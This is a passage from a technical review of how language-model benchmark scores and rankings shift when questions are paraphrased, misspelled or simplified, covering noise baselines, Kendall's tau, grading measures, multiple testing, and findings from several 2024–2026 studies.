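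Noise inflates change rates and lowers worst-case accuracy, but it does not bias the average drop. Suppose that rerunning the originals in the 1,000-question example changes correctness on 50 questions, with 25 losses and 25 gains. The rewrite changed 80, only about 30 more than rerunning did. But random variation produces about as many gains as losses, so it could hardly account for the four-point drop, which came from 60 losses and 20 gains.

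The size of the noise floor varies between studies. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured it on 150 tasks in which a model must call a software function with the right arguments. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and ran every task ten times. Across the ten runs, correctness changed on one task for Llama 3.1 8B, three for Llama 3.3 70B and four for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

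The researchers then made four small changes to the prompts, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools when needed. Each model's accuracy stayed within about two points, but the tasks it solved changed. The paper reports that these changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns did. However, it appears to divide the variation of single results by the variation of averages over 150 tasks, which vary about 12 times less. If both were measured the same way, the ratio would probably be between 1 and 5, so for one of the three models, changing the prompt had hardly more effect than rerunning it.

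Other settings are noisier. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each query, found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed between two runs. According to the paper, this estimate is uncertain because it comes from a single pair of runs, and a configuration change between them explains part of the difference. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the changes, so an estimate of noise from one kind of task may be wrong for another. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends about ten or more runs on fixed inputs before judging whether a change in performance is real.

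Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes *prediction noise*, which comes from a model's varying answers to one question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The difference between them must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Either pairing or averaging reduces this threshold to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing two wordings instead of two models.

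A test of simplified input needs a rerun of the original prompt as a baseline, but that may not be enough, because any new wording might change some answers, whether or not it is simpler. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares targeted changes to medical prompts with both a rerun of the same prompt and a harmless paraphrase that alters the text by a similar amount. Of 14 effects that exceeded the variation between reruns, 12 were indistinguishable from the effect of the paraphrase. Similarly, to attribute a drop in performance to simpler language, an evaluator should show that simplification lowers performance more than an equally extensive paraphrase does.

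### Comparing leaderboards

A rewrite can lower every model's score without changing which model comes first. *Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. It considers every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if both leaderboards put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they do not. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

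Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D on the originals and A, C, B, D on the rewrites. Of the six pairs, only B and C change order, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If all four models lost ten points on the rewrites, τ would still be 1. It can therefore be used to check whether a leaderboard remains useful for choosing between models, but not whether the scores themselves are trustworthy.

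*Same Meaning, Different Scores* calls two rankings strictly equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and moderately equivalent if it is above 0.8, taking the confidence interval into account. Synonym substitution on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gave a tau of 0.93 but met only the moderate standard because the interval reached down to 0.83. The lowest tau in the paper, 0.87, still means that about 16 of the 253 pairs among the 23 models changed order.

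*Spearman's correlation*, another common choice, uses the squared differences in rank, so it gives more weight to a model that moves many places. Some papers also count how often a ranking changes at all. This is much stricter, because one swap between neighbours counts as a change, even though tau for six models would still be 0.87. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of rewrite changed the order of six models in 63% of cases.

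A stable ranking is also weak evidence that the rewrites are valid. Mizrahi and colleagues compared rankings with and without the faulty paraphrases and found a tau between 0.95 and 0.99, excluding one task with a probable scoring error. Faulty rewrites may hurt most models to a similar degree.

### Grading free-text answers

So far, every answer has been either right or wrong. Free-text answers need a grader to judge them, and rewording the input may change an answer's style without changing its content. *Exact match* accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer, usually ignoring punctuation and capitalization. *Token overlap*, or F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer: F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

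Suppose the question is when a factory reached full capacity, and the reference answer is "March 2021".

| Model's answer | Exact match | F1 | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March 2021" | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "It reached full capacity in March 2021." | 0 | 0.44 | Yes |
| "March 2012" | 0 | 0.50 | No |

The full sentence contains both words of the reference, but its five extra words make it score lower than a wrong date. If a conversational rewrite of the question leads the model to answer in full sentences, both measures will show a drop, although the model still knows the date.

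The size of the drop depends on the measure. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replacing words with synonyms in SQuAD lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's score by 5.3 points on exact match, 4.0 on F1 and 2.1 on a neural measure of similar meaning. Some of the lost exact matches may therefore be correct answers worded slightly differently. The comparison is only suggestive, because the three measures use different scales.

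In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much grading contributes to apparent sensitivity. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions and answer format, and graded the same benchmarks in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options and doesn't use a written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge compared the model's written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation was about half a point.

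Fixed rules can work as well as a language-model judge if they recognise equivalent answers. For mathematics problems, the team used software that treats different forms of the same expression as equal, and model rankings were about as stable as with the judge (the average correlation was 0.96 in both cases). Crude grading therefore caused much of the instability.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation, but their own human check found that correctness still varied with the instruction on some questions. People graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 instructions. Correctness was the same under every instruction for 73% of the questions overall, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

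When there is no reference answer, evaluators often ask a judge which of two answers is better, the one to the original question or the one to the reworded version. They report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that one side wins, with a tie counting as half a win. If the answers to the originals win 110 of 200 comparisons, lose 70 and tie 20, their win rate is (110 + 10) ÷ 200, or 60%. If the judge prefers long answers and the model replies more briefly to simply worded questions, the answers to the originals would win even if both were equally correct, though some readers of plain language might prefer the shorter one. Evaluators can guard against this by asking about correctness separately and comparing answers of similar length.

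Formatting errors should also be counted separately. Chen and colleagues found that malformed output caused 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures but under 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. If a rewrite disturbs only the format of a model's output, the solution may be a better parser (the program that extracts the answer), but a single accuracy figure would not reveal this.

### Many tests and related items

An evaluator who runs many significance tests will find some significant drops by chance. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* compares 23 models on three benchmarks with two kinds of rewrite, for 138 comparisons in total. Even if no rewrite had any effect, about seven of them would be expected to fall below the usual 5% threshold. The paper reports no correction for this. That doesn't cast doubt on its large drops on MMLU, but a result that only just passes the threshold is weak evidence. The simplest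 remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 138, or about 0.0004. The drop in the 1,000-question example would easily meet this stricter threshold.

Searching for the most extreme case creates the same problem, even without a formal test. Mizrahi and colleagues found a pair of instructions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models in 15 of their 25 tasks. But each task had well over 100 instructions, which make thousands of pairs, and each instruction was tested on only 100 examples, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop among several rewrites for each group of changes, and this figure is biased upward for the same reason.

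Results on rewrites of the same question are also correlated, because a model that fails on one version will probably fail on most of the others. Suppose a test uses five rewrites of each of 1,000 questions, giving 5,000 results. If the correlation between results on the same question is r, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (5 − 1) × r times as large as it would be for independent results. With r = 0.8, the factor is 4.2, so the 5,000 results carry about as much information as 1,190 independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

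To avoid this, an evaluator can average the differences within each question and then calculate the uncertainty across the 1,000 questions. Another option is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws random samples from the data. These samples should consist of whole questions with all their versions. Questions that share a text should also be grouped together. AMEGA, the medical benchmark in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, has 1,337 grading criteria, but they come from 135 questions about only 20 patient cases. An error about one case may cause a model to fail many criteria at once.

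### What evaluators report in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations combine these measures in different ways and have no common standard.

| Work | Main measures | Identical input run again? |
|---|---|---|
| *On Robustness and Reliability* | Number of different answers, accuracy over random mixtures of paraphrases, Kendall's tau | No, most probable answer only |
| *Flaw or Artifact?* | Standard deviation across instructions, Spearman's correlation | No, most probable words only |
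| *Same Meaning, Different Scores* | Accuracy drop, McNemar's test, Kendall's tau | No, temperature zero and a fixed seed |
| *Brittlebench* | Largest drop, spread, share of variance, Spearman's correlation | No, a single run |
| *Noise Floor Audit* | Standard deviation of paired differences, share of tasks that ever change | Yes, ten runs of the original and five of each variant |
| *Compared to What?* | Shift in the distribution of answers | Yes, with a paraphrase baseline as well |

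Four of the six studies did not rerun identical inputs. Three of these used settings that reduce randomness, which should keep variation between identical runs low but, as the function-calling tasks showed, does not always eliminate it. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each input only once, the variance they attribute to wording may include random variation, and they treat it as an upper bound.

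*On Robustness and Reliability* uses random mixtures of phrasings, a practical way to imitate users who all phrase things differently. For each question, a program randomly picks the original or one of five paraphrases. Repeating this process 1,000 times gives a distribution of accuracies. The paper counts a model's performance as degraded if its score on the original questions lies above the middle half of this distribution. That threshold is low, because a score drawn at random from the same distribution would exceed it a quarter of the time.

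## How much do scores change when only the wording changes?

Published losses range from zero to about ten percentage points, even for a single model. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, where a program replaced words with synonyms throughout. In the experiment by Romanou and colleagues, the same model lost less than one point on average across six benchmarks, even with the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase. A reported drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers made and checked their rewrites.

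### Synonyms and sentence structure in 23 models

For *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered 15,858 questions from MMLU, 1,000 from SQuAD and 135 from AMEGA, where a language model scores free-text answers to clinical questions against medical guidelines. The models then answered the same questions reworded with synonyms, and again with altered sentence structure. The table gives the average drop in score across all models, and Kendall's tau between the model rankings before and after rewriting.

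| Benchmark and score | Drop with synonyms | Drop with new structure | Tau, synonyms | Tau, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in % | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, F1 in % | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Models vary widely around these averages. Each cell in the next table gives the original score, the drop with synonyms and the drop with new structure.

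| Model | MMLU | SQuAD (F1) | AMEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1 / 9.7 / 2.4 | 87.3 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 39.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 / 9.3 / 1.6 | 92.6 / 3.5 / 2.3 | 32.7 / 0.5 / 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6 / 10.2 / 2.2 | 83.7 / 3.6 / 2.6 | 37.4 / 1.9 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 8.1 / 2.3 | 86.6 / 3.4 / 2.1 | 29.8 / 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 / 2.7 / 0.8 | 77.6 / 4.4 / 5.3 | 26.9 / 0.7 / 0.9 |

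Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores significantly (p < 0.001) for 22 of the 23 models, but on AMEGA the drop was significant at the usual 5% level for only nine. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the synonyms, but its score fell about as much as those of other models with similar accuracy.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar. They also warn that the top model on a leaderboard may just be the one that best fits the benchmark's wording. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th to 12th place when words were replaced with synonyms, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th when sentence structures were changed.

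Model rankings changed least on MMLU, although scores dropped most there. Accuracies ranged from 13% to 86%, and most models lost a similar amount, so few changed places. On AMEGA, 12 of the 23 models originally scored between 34 and 38 out of 50, so a one-point change can move a model several places. The reshuffling there is partly due to how close the original scores were.

When words were replaced with synonyms, larger models' scores tended to drop more on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). The researchers take this as evidence against the common assumption that larger models are always more robust.

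### A technical term in the answer options

The paper illustrates its method with a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed that some motives are more essential to survival than others. The question asks which approach expresses this idea, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version replaces this with "Ladder of necessities".

In the correct option, the rewriting model replaced "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, with "Ladder of necessities". In the wrong options, it changed "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing" and "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory of motivation, to "Anticipation-benefit". Kostić and colleagues had instructed the model to keep technical terms. They report no human check that might have caught these changes, and the paper has no section on limitations.

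Someone who understands Maslow's theory can still answer the rewritten question by working out that a ladder of necessities is the closest match, and a model with the same understanding should manage it too. But the question is harder, because the reader now has to decode an odd phrase as well as know the theory. If a statistics question offered "standard error" and "standard deviation" as options, replacing them with "normal mistake" and "normal departure" would leave even a statistician guessing.

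The results suggest that rewording the answer options affects scores. On SQuAD, where the correct answer stayed untouched, synonyms lowered scores by only 0.7 points more than new sentence structures did. On MMLU, where the rewriting model could reword the options, the gap was 6.1 points. In the Maslow example, the changes to sentence structure left all four options as they were. The MMLU comparison therefore mixes the effect of changing vocabulary rather than grammar with the effect of altering the options.

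The amount of rewriting also differed. The synonym version of the Maslow question changes five words in the question and every option, while the structural version only reorders the question's two sentences. Any MMLU question without a suitable sentence presumably stayed the same, which would reduce the average effect of changing the structure.

Other results are good evidence for the paper's interpretation. Synonyms also lowered average scores on SQuAD, where the answers were protected, and on AMEGA, which has no answer options to damage. On both benchmarks, synonyms lowered scores more than new sentence structures did, and the drops appeared in models from several developers. Damaged answer options could explain much of the result on MMLU, but probably not the smaller drops on the other two benchmarks.

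### How many damaged questions would explain the drop?

A simple calculation, which does not appear in the paper, can test whether damaged questions are a plausible explanation. Suppose that rewriting makes a share v of the questions unanswerable, and that the model then guesses among four options. If A is its original accuracy, its new accuracy A′ is:

A′ = (1 − v) × A + v × 25%

The drop is therefore v × (A − 25%), so v is the drop divided by (A − 25%). This assumes that the damaged questions were originally as difficult as the others. If damage to the rewrites caused the whole drop, v should be about the same for every model, since they all answered the same questions.

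| Model | Accuracy above guessing | Drop with synonyms | Estimated v |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.1 | 9.7 | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.4 | 9.3 | 16.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 44.6 | 10.2 | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 | 8.1 | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.8 | 2.7 | 19.6% |

The largest drop in this table is almost four times the smallest, but the largest v is only about one and a half times the smallest. Among the 21 models that clearly beat guessing, v ranges from 14.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 23.7% (Qwen3 4B) and averages 18.4%. The other two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 270M, scored so close to guessing that their scores could barely fall.

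v is roughly constant, but it falls somewhat as models improve. It averages about 21% for the nine models with less than 70% accuracy and about 16% for the six with more than 80%. A likely reason is that stronger models can work out more of the strange phrases, as a knowledgeable person would.

Larger models lose more points on MMLU, mainly because they have more correct answers to lose, but they tend to lose a smaller share of what they could lose. Among the 15 openly available models that beat guessing, v falls as size increases (a correlation of about −0.7).

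A damage rate of 18% is high but not implausible. Human checkers rejected 10–30% of rewrites in most tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, although the checkers were not judging whether a question could still be answered.

However, a roughly constant v could also reflect a shared dependence on familiar wording rather than faulty rewrites. Language models learn from much of the same text, so many of them may know Maslow's theory mainly through the words "hierarchy of needs". If each model knew about 18% of its answers only through phrases like this, and guessed when the phrase was removed, the scores would follow the same formula, so average scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

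Results for individual questions could show whether a drop in scores comes from the rewriting or from the models. An evaluator could collect the questions that most models answered correctly only in the original wording, and give the rewritten versions to people who know the subject. The rewrite is at fault if the experts also fail, and otherwise the models are. The evaluator could also reword each question but keep its original answer options, to see how much the drop shrinks. Kostić and colleagues have published their rewritten benchmarks, so other researchers can run these checks.

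### Paraphrased questions with the original options

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They kept the answer options and their order, which avoids the problem of reworded options. The benchmarks included MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage.

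Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical mixture of wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a tau above 0.9 on every benchmark.

The paper reports an average accuracy of 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, and its results for the original questions average about 59% across the six benchmarks. This suggests a drop of around five points, but the paper doesn't state an average drop, and the two averages may not cover the same questions and models.

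Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. Across the six wordings of a question, models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave three different answers to 2–5% and chose all four options for less than 1%. These percentages include weak models that apparently always chose the same option, so the other models' answers must have varied more often.

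The paraphrases also have weaknesses. Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. HellaSwag questions are unfinished passages, so the paraphrase may add an ending that conflicts with the correct one. They also told it to avoid negations, which is awkward when a question asks which statement is not true. The paper leaves manual checks of the paraphrases to future work.

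Accuracy was equal on the first and fifth paraphrases, which the researchers take as a sign that the versions are equivalent. But this shows only that neither set was harder than the other, and both could be harder than the originals.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword the questions in three ways: by changing words, by changing the structure, and freely. Three human experts in AI rated samples for quality, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The table gives each model's drop on whichever of the three kinds lowered its score most, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. It also gives the drop caused by changes such as typing errors and split or merged words.

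| Model | Drop with paraphrases | Drop with typing errors and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.18 | 9.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 9.42 |

Even the worst kind of paraphrase did not lower Llama 3.1 8B's average score across the six benchmarks here, and the best kind raised it by about three points. In the synonym experiment, the same model lost 8.1 points on MMLU, which is also one of the six. If paraphrasing had caused a loss that large on MMLU, it would have taken large gains on the other five benchmarks to offset it.

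These results support the view that the rewrites caused much of the earlier drop, but they don't prove it. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by using more standard language or a style that models handle better. If so, the paraphrases would hide a weakness that another person's wording would expose. The raters judged the quality of the paraphrases, but even a highly rated paraphrase could change the answer to an exam question.

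GPT-5 is the exception, losing more than five points on paraphrases that barely affected the other models, so faulty rewrites alone are an unlikely explanation. The team ran it with minimal reasoning because many evaluators do so to save computation, so its results may be a poor guide to how it performs with more reasoning.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also found large differences between models. Its six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that referred to things indirectly. On the indirect versions, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B each dropped 14.6 points, but GPT-4o gained 0.6. DeepSeek-R1 dropped only 3.2 points, but its score on the originals was just 29.2%, which left little room for a drop. Indirect wording may also add a reasoning step, because the model first has to work out what is being referred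 to. The average drop of 5.1 points on ordinary paraphrases is therefore the better measure of sensitivity to wording.

### Small edits checked by people

Large score drops on unchecked rewrites are hard to interpret, so smaller, more carefully checked experiments are useful. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues used about 100 edited items for each kind of change. Recruited annotators checked the edited texts for the classification tasks, and the researchers checked those for mathematics and instruction following.

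The measure counts gains as well as losses, so it will usually be higher than the drop in accuracy. The table gives averages for five large language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1), calculated from each model's results.

| Edit | Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 19.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
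| Replacing a word | 11.6% | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Casual style | 14.6% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Singlish | 13.7% | 3.0% | 12.8% |
| Misspelling | 4.5% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The effect of an edit depended heavily on the task. Changing a sentence to the passive swapped the positions of the two people a pronoun might refer to, and this changed whether the answer was correct on 30.5% of the items for Llama 3.1 405B and 9.5% for GPT-5. The same edit hardly mattered in mathematics, where it left the numbers and the relations between them unchanged. The small percentages are only roughly comparable, since 1% is a single item.

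Negation had a large effect in all three of these tasks, but adding "not" changes the meaning and often the correct answer, not just the wording. In mathematics, it changed correctness on 12.8% of the items, mainly because models failed to take the new condition into account. This is a weakness, but a different one from what a paraphrase test measures, which is whether models react to rewording that preserves the meaning. Without negation, the average for mathematics falls from 2.9% to 2.1%.

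In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that natural edits, such as changes in syntax or style, generally affect models more than spelling errors do. This seems to contradict *Brittlebench*, where Romanou and colleagues found that typing errors and similar changes did far more harm than paraphrases. The results probably differ because *FLUKE* keeps its edits as small as possible, while the typing-error test in *Brittlebench* gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled. Any claim that one kind of rewrite is worse than another depends on how much of the text each one changes.

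*FLUKE* also tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematics. Correctness changed on 10.8% of items for the 8B model, 4.2% for the 70B model and 5.5% for the 405B model. Increasing model size improved robustness up to a point, mostly to changes in spelling and syntax, but all three models still had difficulty with negation. Telling GPT-5 that a text had been edited, and how, did not consistently improve its results.

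### Medical questions

A model that changes its diagnosis because of a synonym could harm a patient. Alkaeed (2026) claims in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that even minor changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. The experiment tested five models on samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3 (a medical version of Llama 3), and two older medical models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

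The main results report the share of responses that were valid, but do not directly show how often the models chose the correct option. The valid share was 98.1–99.4% for the original questions, 95.7–96.3% after changes to words and 93.2–94.8% after changes to sentence structure. Alkaeed later describes a similar fall, from 98–99% to 94–95%, as a fall in accuracy, but the paper defines this measure only as valid responses divided by all responses. An accuracy of 98% would also be surprising for BioBERT, which was designed to analyse text rather than write answers and received no training for this task.

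Other measures compare the wording of the model's response with a reference answer. In one worked example, a model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease before and after a change of vocabulary. The similarity score still fell from 0.97 to 0.75, apparently because the second response used different labels and a different explanation.

The rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the original text. A program chose medical synonyms by comparing embeddings, and one of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument doctors use to do it. Alkaeed acknowledges that such similarity measures can miss negations and details such as the stage of a disease.

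In another example, a model changed its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs because the prompt's sentence structure changed. That would be a serious failure if the two prompts were equivalent, but readers can't check this because the paper gives only the original prompt in full. AMEGA offers better evidence about medical questions, and scores there fell by an average of only 1.25 points out of 50.

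### Reasoning and the newest models

Evidence is mixed on whether writing out intermediate steps before answering, as some current models do, helps them handle unusual wording. In *FLUKE*, GPT-5 was the most stable model at resolving pronouns, but DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, was the least stable at finding names in a text. Romanou and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 questions with typing errors, missing words or extra spaces, and asking it to reason step by step reduced its average score drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. When Lunardi and colleagues had models produce five chains of reasoning and take a majority vote, consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%.

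*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the standard and "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on clean text, but the Thinking version lost 14.7 points on average when the researchers added keyboard errors. This was the largest such drop among the leading commercial systems in the study. Accuracy fell most on grade-school mathematics. If the errors also changed digits, some of those problems would have had a different correct answer.

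That experiment tested typing errors, not paraphrases. No one appears to have published a test of meaning-preserving paraphrases on a model released in 2026, although developers may run such tests privately. The best evidence on paraphrases therefore comes from models about a year old or older, and newer models may do better or worse.

The closest test from a developer is in Anthropic's April 2026 document describing its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff rewrote 100 questions about scientific charts by hand to check whether models had memorised the answers. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. But the staff deliberately changed the correct answers, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. The result suggests that these models can handle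 new questions of similar difficulty, but it does not show whether they would give the same answer if only a question's wording changed.

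## What happens when text or prompts are put into simpler language?

In English, language models usually do somewhat worse on simplified text, but the loss ranges from nothing to about 20 percentage points, depending largely on which program did the simplifying. Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Anschütz and colleagues, who simplified the text to be classified and left the instruction unchanged. Other researchers have shortened the instruction, or simplified sentences before translating them, and some translations improved.

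### Changed predictions on texts that people simplified

Anschütz and colleagues (2024) gathered sentence pairs that people had simplified or matched by hand: about 61,000 in English from Newsela, 2,100 in German and 3,000 in Italian. They ran ten ready-made classifiers on both versions of each sentence. Depending on the language, the classifiers predicted topic, sentiment, emotion, toxicity or whether a text was fake news.

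The prediction changed for about 20% of the pairs on average, and for up to 50% on Newsela. In all three languages, the rate rose with the level of simplification. The amount of editing explains little of the change, since the correlation between the number of edited characters and the number of classifiers that changed their prediction was only about 0.35 in each language.

These rates count all changed predictions, and without correct labels there is no way to tell which changes corrected a mistake. Strong simplification also removes content, as Devaraj and colleagues found at Newsela's easiest level. The missing content may justify a different prediction, which would also make the rate rise with the level of simplification.

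Many of the sentiment changes were small. The English sentiment classifier uses a five-step scale. When the researchers ignored single-step shifts, such as from "strongly negative" to "negative", the prediction change rate fell by more than 20 points. For emotion, merging the seven categories into three groups lowered the rate by only five points. On both tasks, the remaining changes still became more frequent as simplification got stronger.

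The team also examined which kinds of edit changed the models' predictions. In the Italian Wikipedia data, word-level edits did so at least as often as rephrasing or splitting sentences. Replacing all names with "NAME" in both versions made the English fake-news and emotion classifiers more consistent, but it made the topic classifier less consistent, probably because the sentences became more ambiguous.

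GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the specialised classifier at detecting fake news. On the other tasks it was only slightly more consistent, and on strongly simplified sentences its emotion labels changed almost as often as the classifier's.

The Italian classifiers changed their predictions least, although they were among the weakest. The Italian topic classifier is right only 57% of the time on a standard test and changed 10% of its predictions, while the English one is right 94% of the time and changed more than 30%. Anschütz and colleagues suggest that English collections may contain more factual errors. The Italian data also include many pairs with a single edit. And a classifier that gives most sentences the same label will look consistent, as the baseline of Elazar and colleagues did.

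### Accuracy on simplified English

The 2025 study used six news datasets, three in English, two in German and one in Russian. The datasets had correct labels, so Anschütz and colleagues could measure accuracy. They simplified the texts with nine simplifiers, of which five worked only in English, one in German, one in Russian, and two in all three languages. They then gave the original and simplified texts to four language models: Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (not used for Russian), and GPT-4o-mini. They didn't tell the models which version they were given.

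The next table shows the accuracy drop for each English dataset, averaged over the four models, with gains shown as negative drops. AG News has four broad topics, and TL;DR has five categories of mostly technical news. The readability and MeaningBERT scores are for the financial news sentences, which had a Flesch score of 55.4 before simplification.

| Simplifier | Flesch score | MeaningBERT | Drop, financial sentiment (range) | Drop, AG News | Drop, TL;DR |
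|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISSIM | 59.4 | 90.4 | 0.4 (−8.0 to 7.1) | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Medeasi | 65.7 | 85.1 | 0.9 (−0.6 to 2.0) | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| MILES | 61.8 | 84.8 | 5.5 (4.0 to 9.0) | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| MUSS | 59.0 | 83.3 | 4.1 (1.5 to 7.0) | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8 | 78.7 | 3.1 (0.7 to 6.5) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| SimplifyText | 65.5 | 76.7 | 9.0 (5.9 to 14.4) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Cochrane | 73.3 | 50.2 | 15.5 (10.1 to 20.6) | 0.9 | 2.9 |

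Of the 84 comparisons summarised in the table, 40 show a significant drop and only two show a significant gain. Both gains are for Llama 3.1 8B on text from DISSIM, which splits sentences without changing the vocabulary. Chance would produce about four significant results in total, so it can't explain the pattern.

On the financial news, accuracy fell most when the simplifier preserved the least meaning. Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.57 points on the output of the Cochrane simplifier, which scored only about 50 on MeaningBERT. Across the seven simplifiers, the correlation between the MeaningBERT score and the average drop is −0.92, and still −0.74 without Cochrane. Readability alone matters less. Medeasi and SimplifyText produced equally readable sentences, but the models lost ten times as much accuracy on SimplifyText's output, which scored lower on both measures of meaning.

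MILES, which replaces uncommon words with common ones, is the exception. It scored about 85 on MeaningBERT, almost the same as Medeasi, but all four models lost 4 to 9 points. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters more to the models than the number of edits. Alternatively, MILES may sometimes replace the one word that determines the label, which would barely change a score for the whole sentence. To decide between these explanations, people would have to label MILES's output without seeing the originals.

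Faulty rewrites can't explain all of the Cochrane result either. On the same rewrites, Llama 3.1 70B lost 10.1 points, about 13% of its original score, while the 8B model lost 30%. If changes to the correct answers were the only cause, the two models should have lost similar shares. At least part of the 8B model's loss therefore seems to come from the model itself.

Simplification affected topic classification much less. Only 52% of Cochrane's AG News rewrites passed FactCC, the automatic consistency check, yet the models lost less than one point on them on average. GPT-4o-mini had no significant loss on either topic dataset with any simplifier.

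When GPT-4o-mini wrote the simplifications, only four of twelve changes were statistically significant, three of them for Llama 3.1 8B. This is partly because the samples were small. To save money, the team used GPT-4o-mini on only 970 of the 4,846 financial sentences and 760 of the 7,600 AG News items. A 3.2-point loss on the 970 sentences was not significant, but a 1.0-point loss on all 4,846 was.

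Anschütz and colleagues also trained small classifiers on each English dataset, once on the original texts and once on SimplifyText's simplified versions. Training on simplified text made most of the drops smaller, but it lowered accuracy on the original AG News texts from 94.5% to 90.3%. The published figures for these classifiers seem to contain an error. The paper reports that a loss of 1.58 points on all 7,600 AG News items is not significant, but that is a net loss of 120 correct answers. With accuracy this high, too few other answers could have changed for chance to explain that loss. The team has published its predictions, so other researchers can check.

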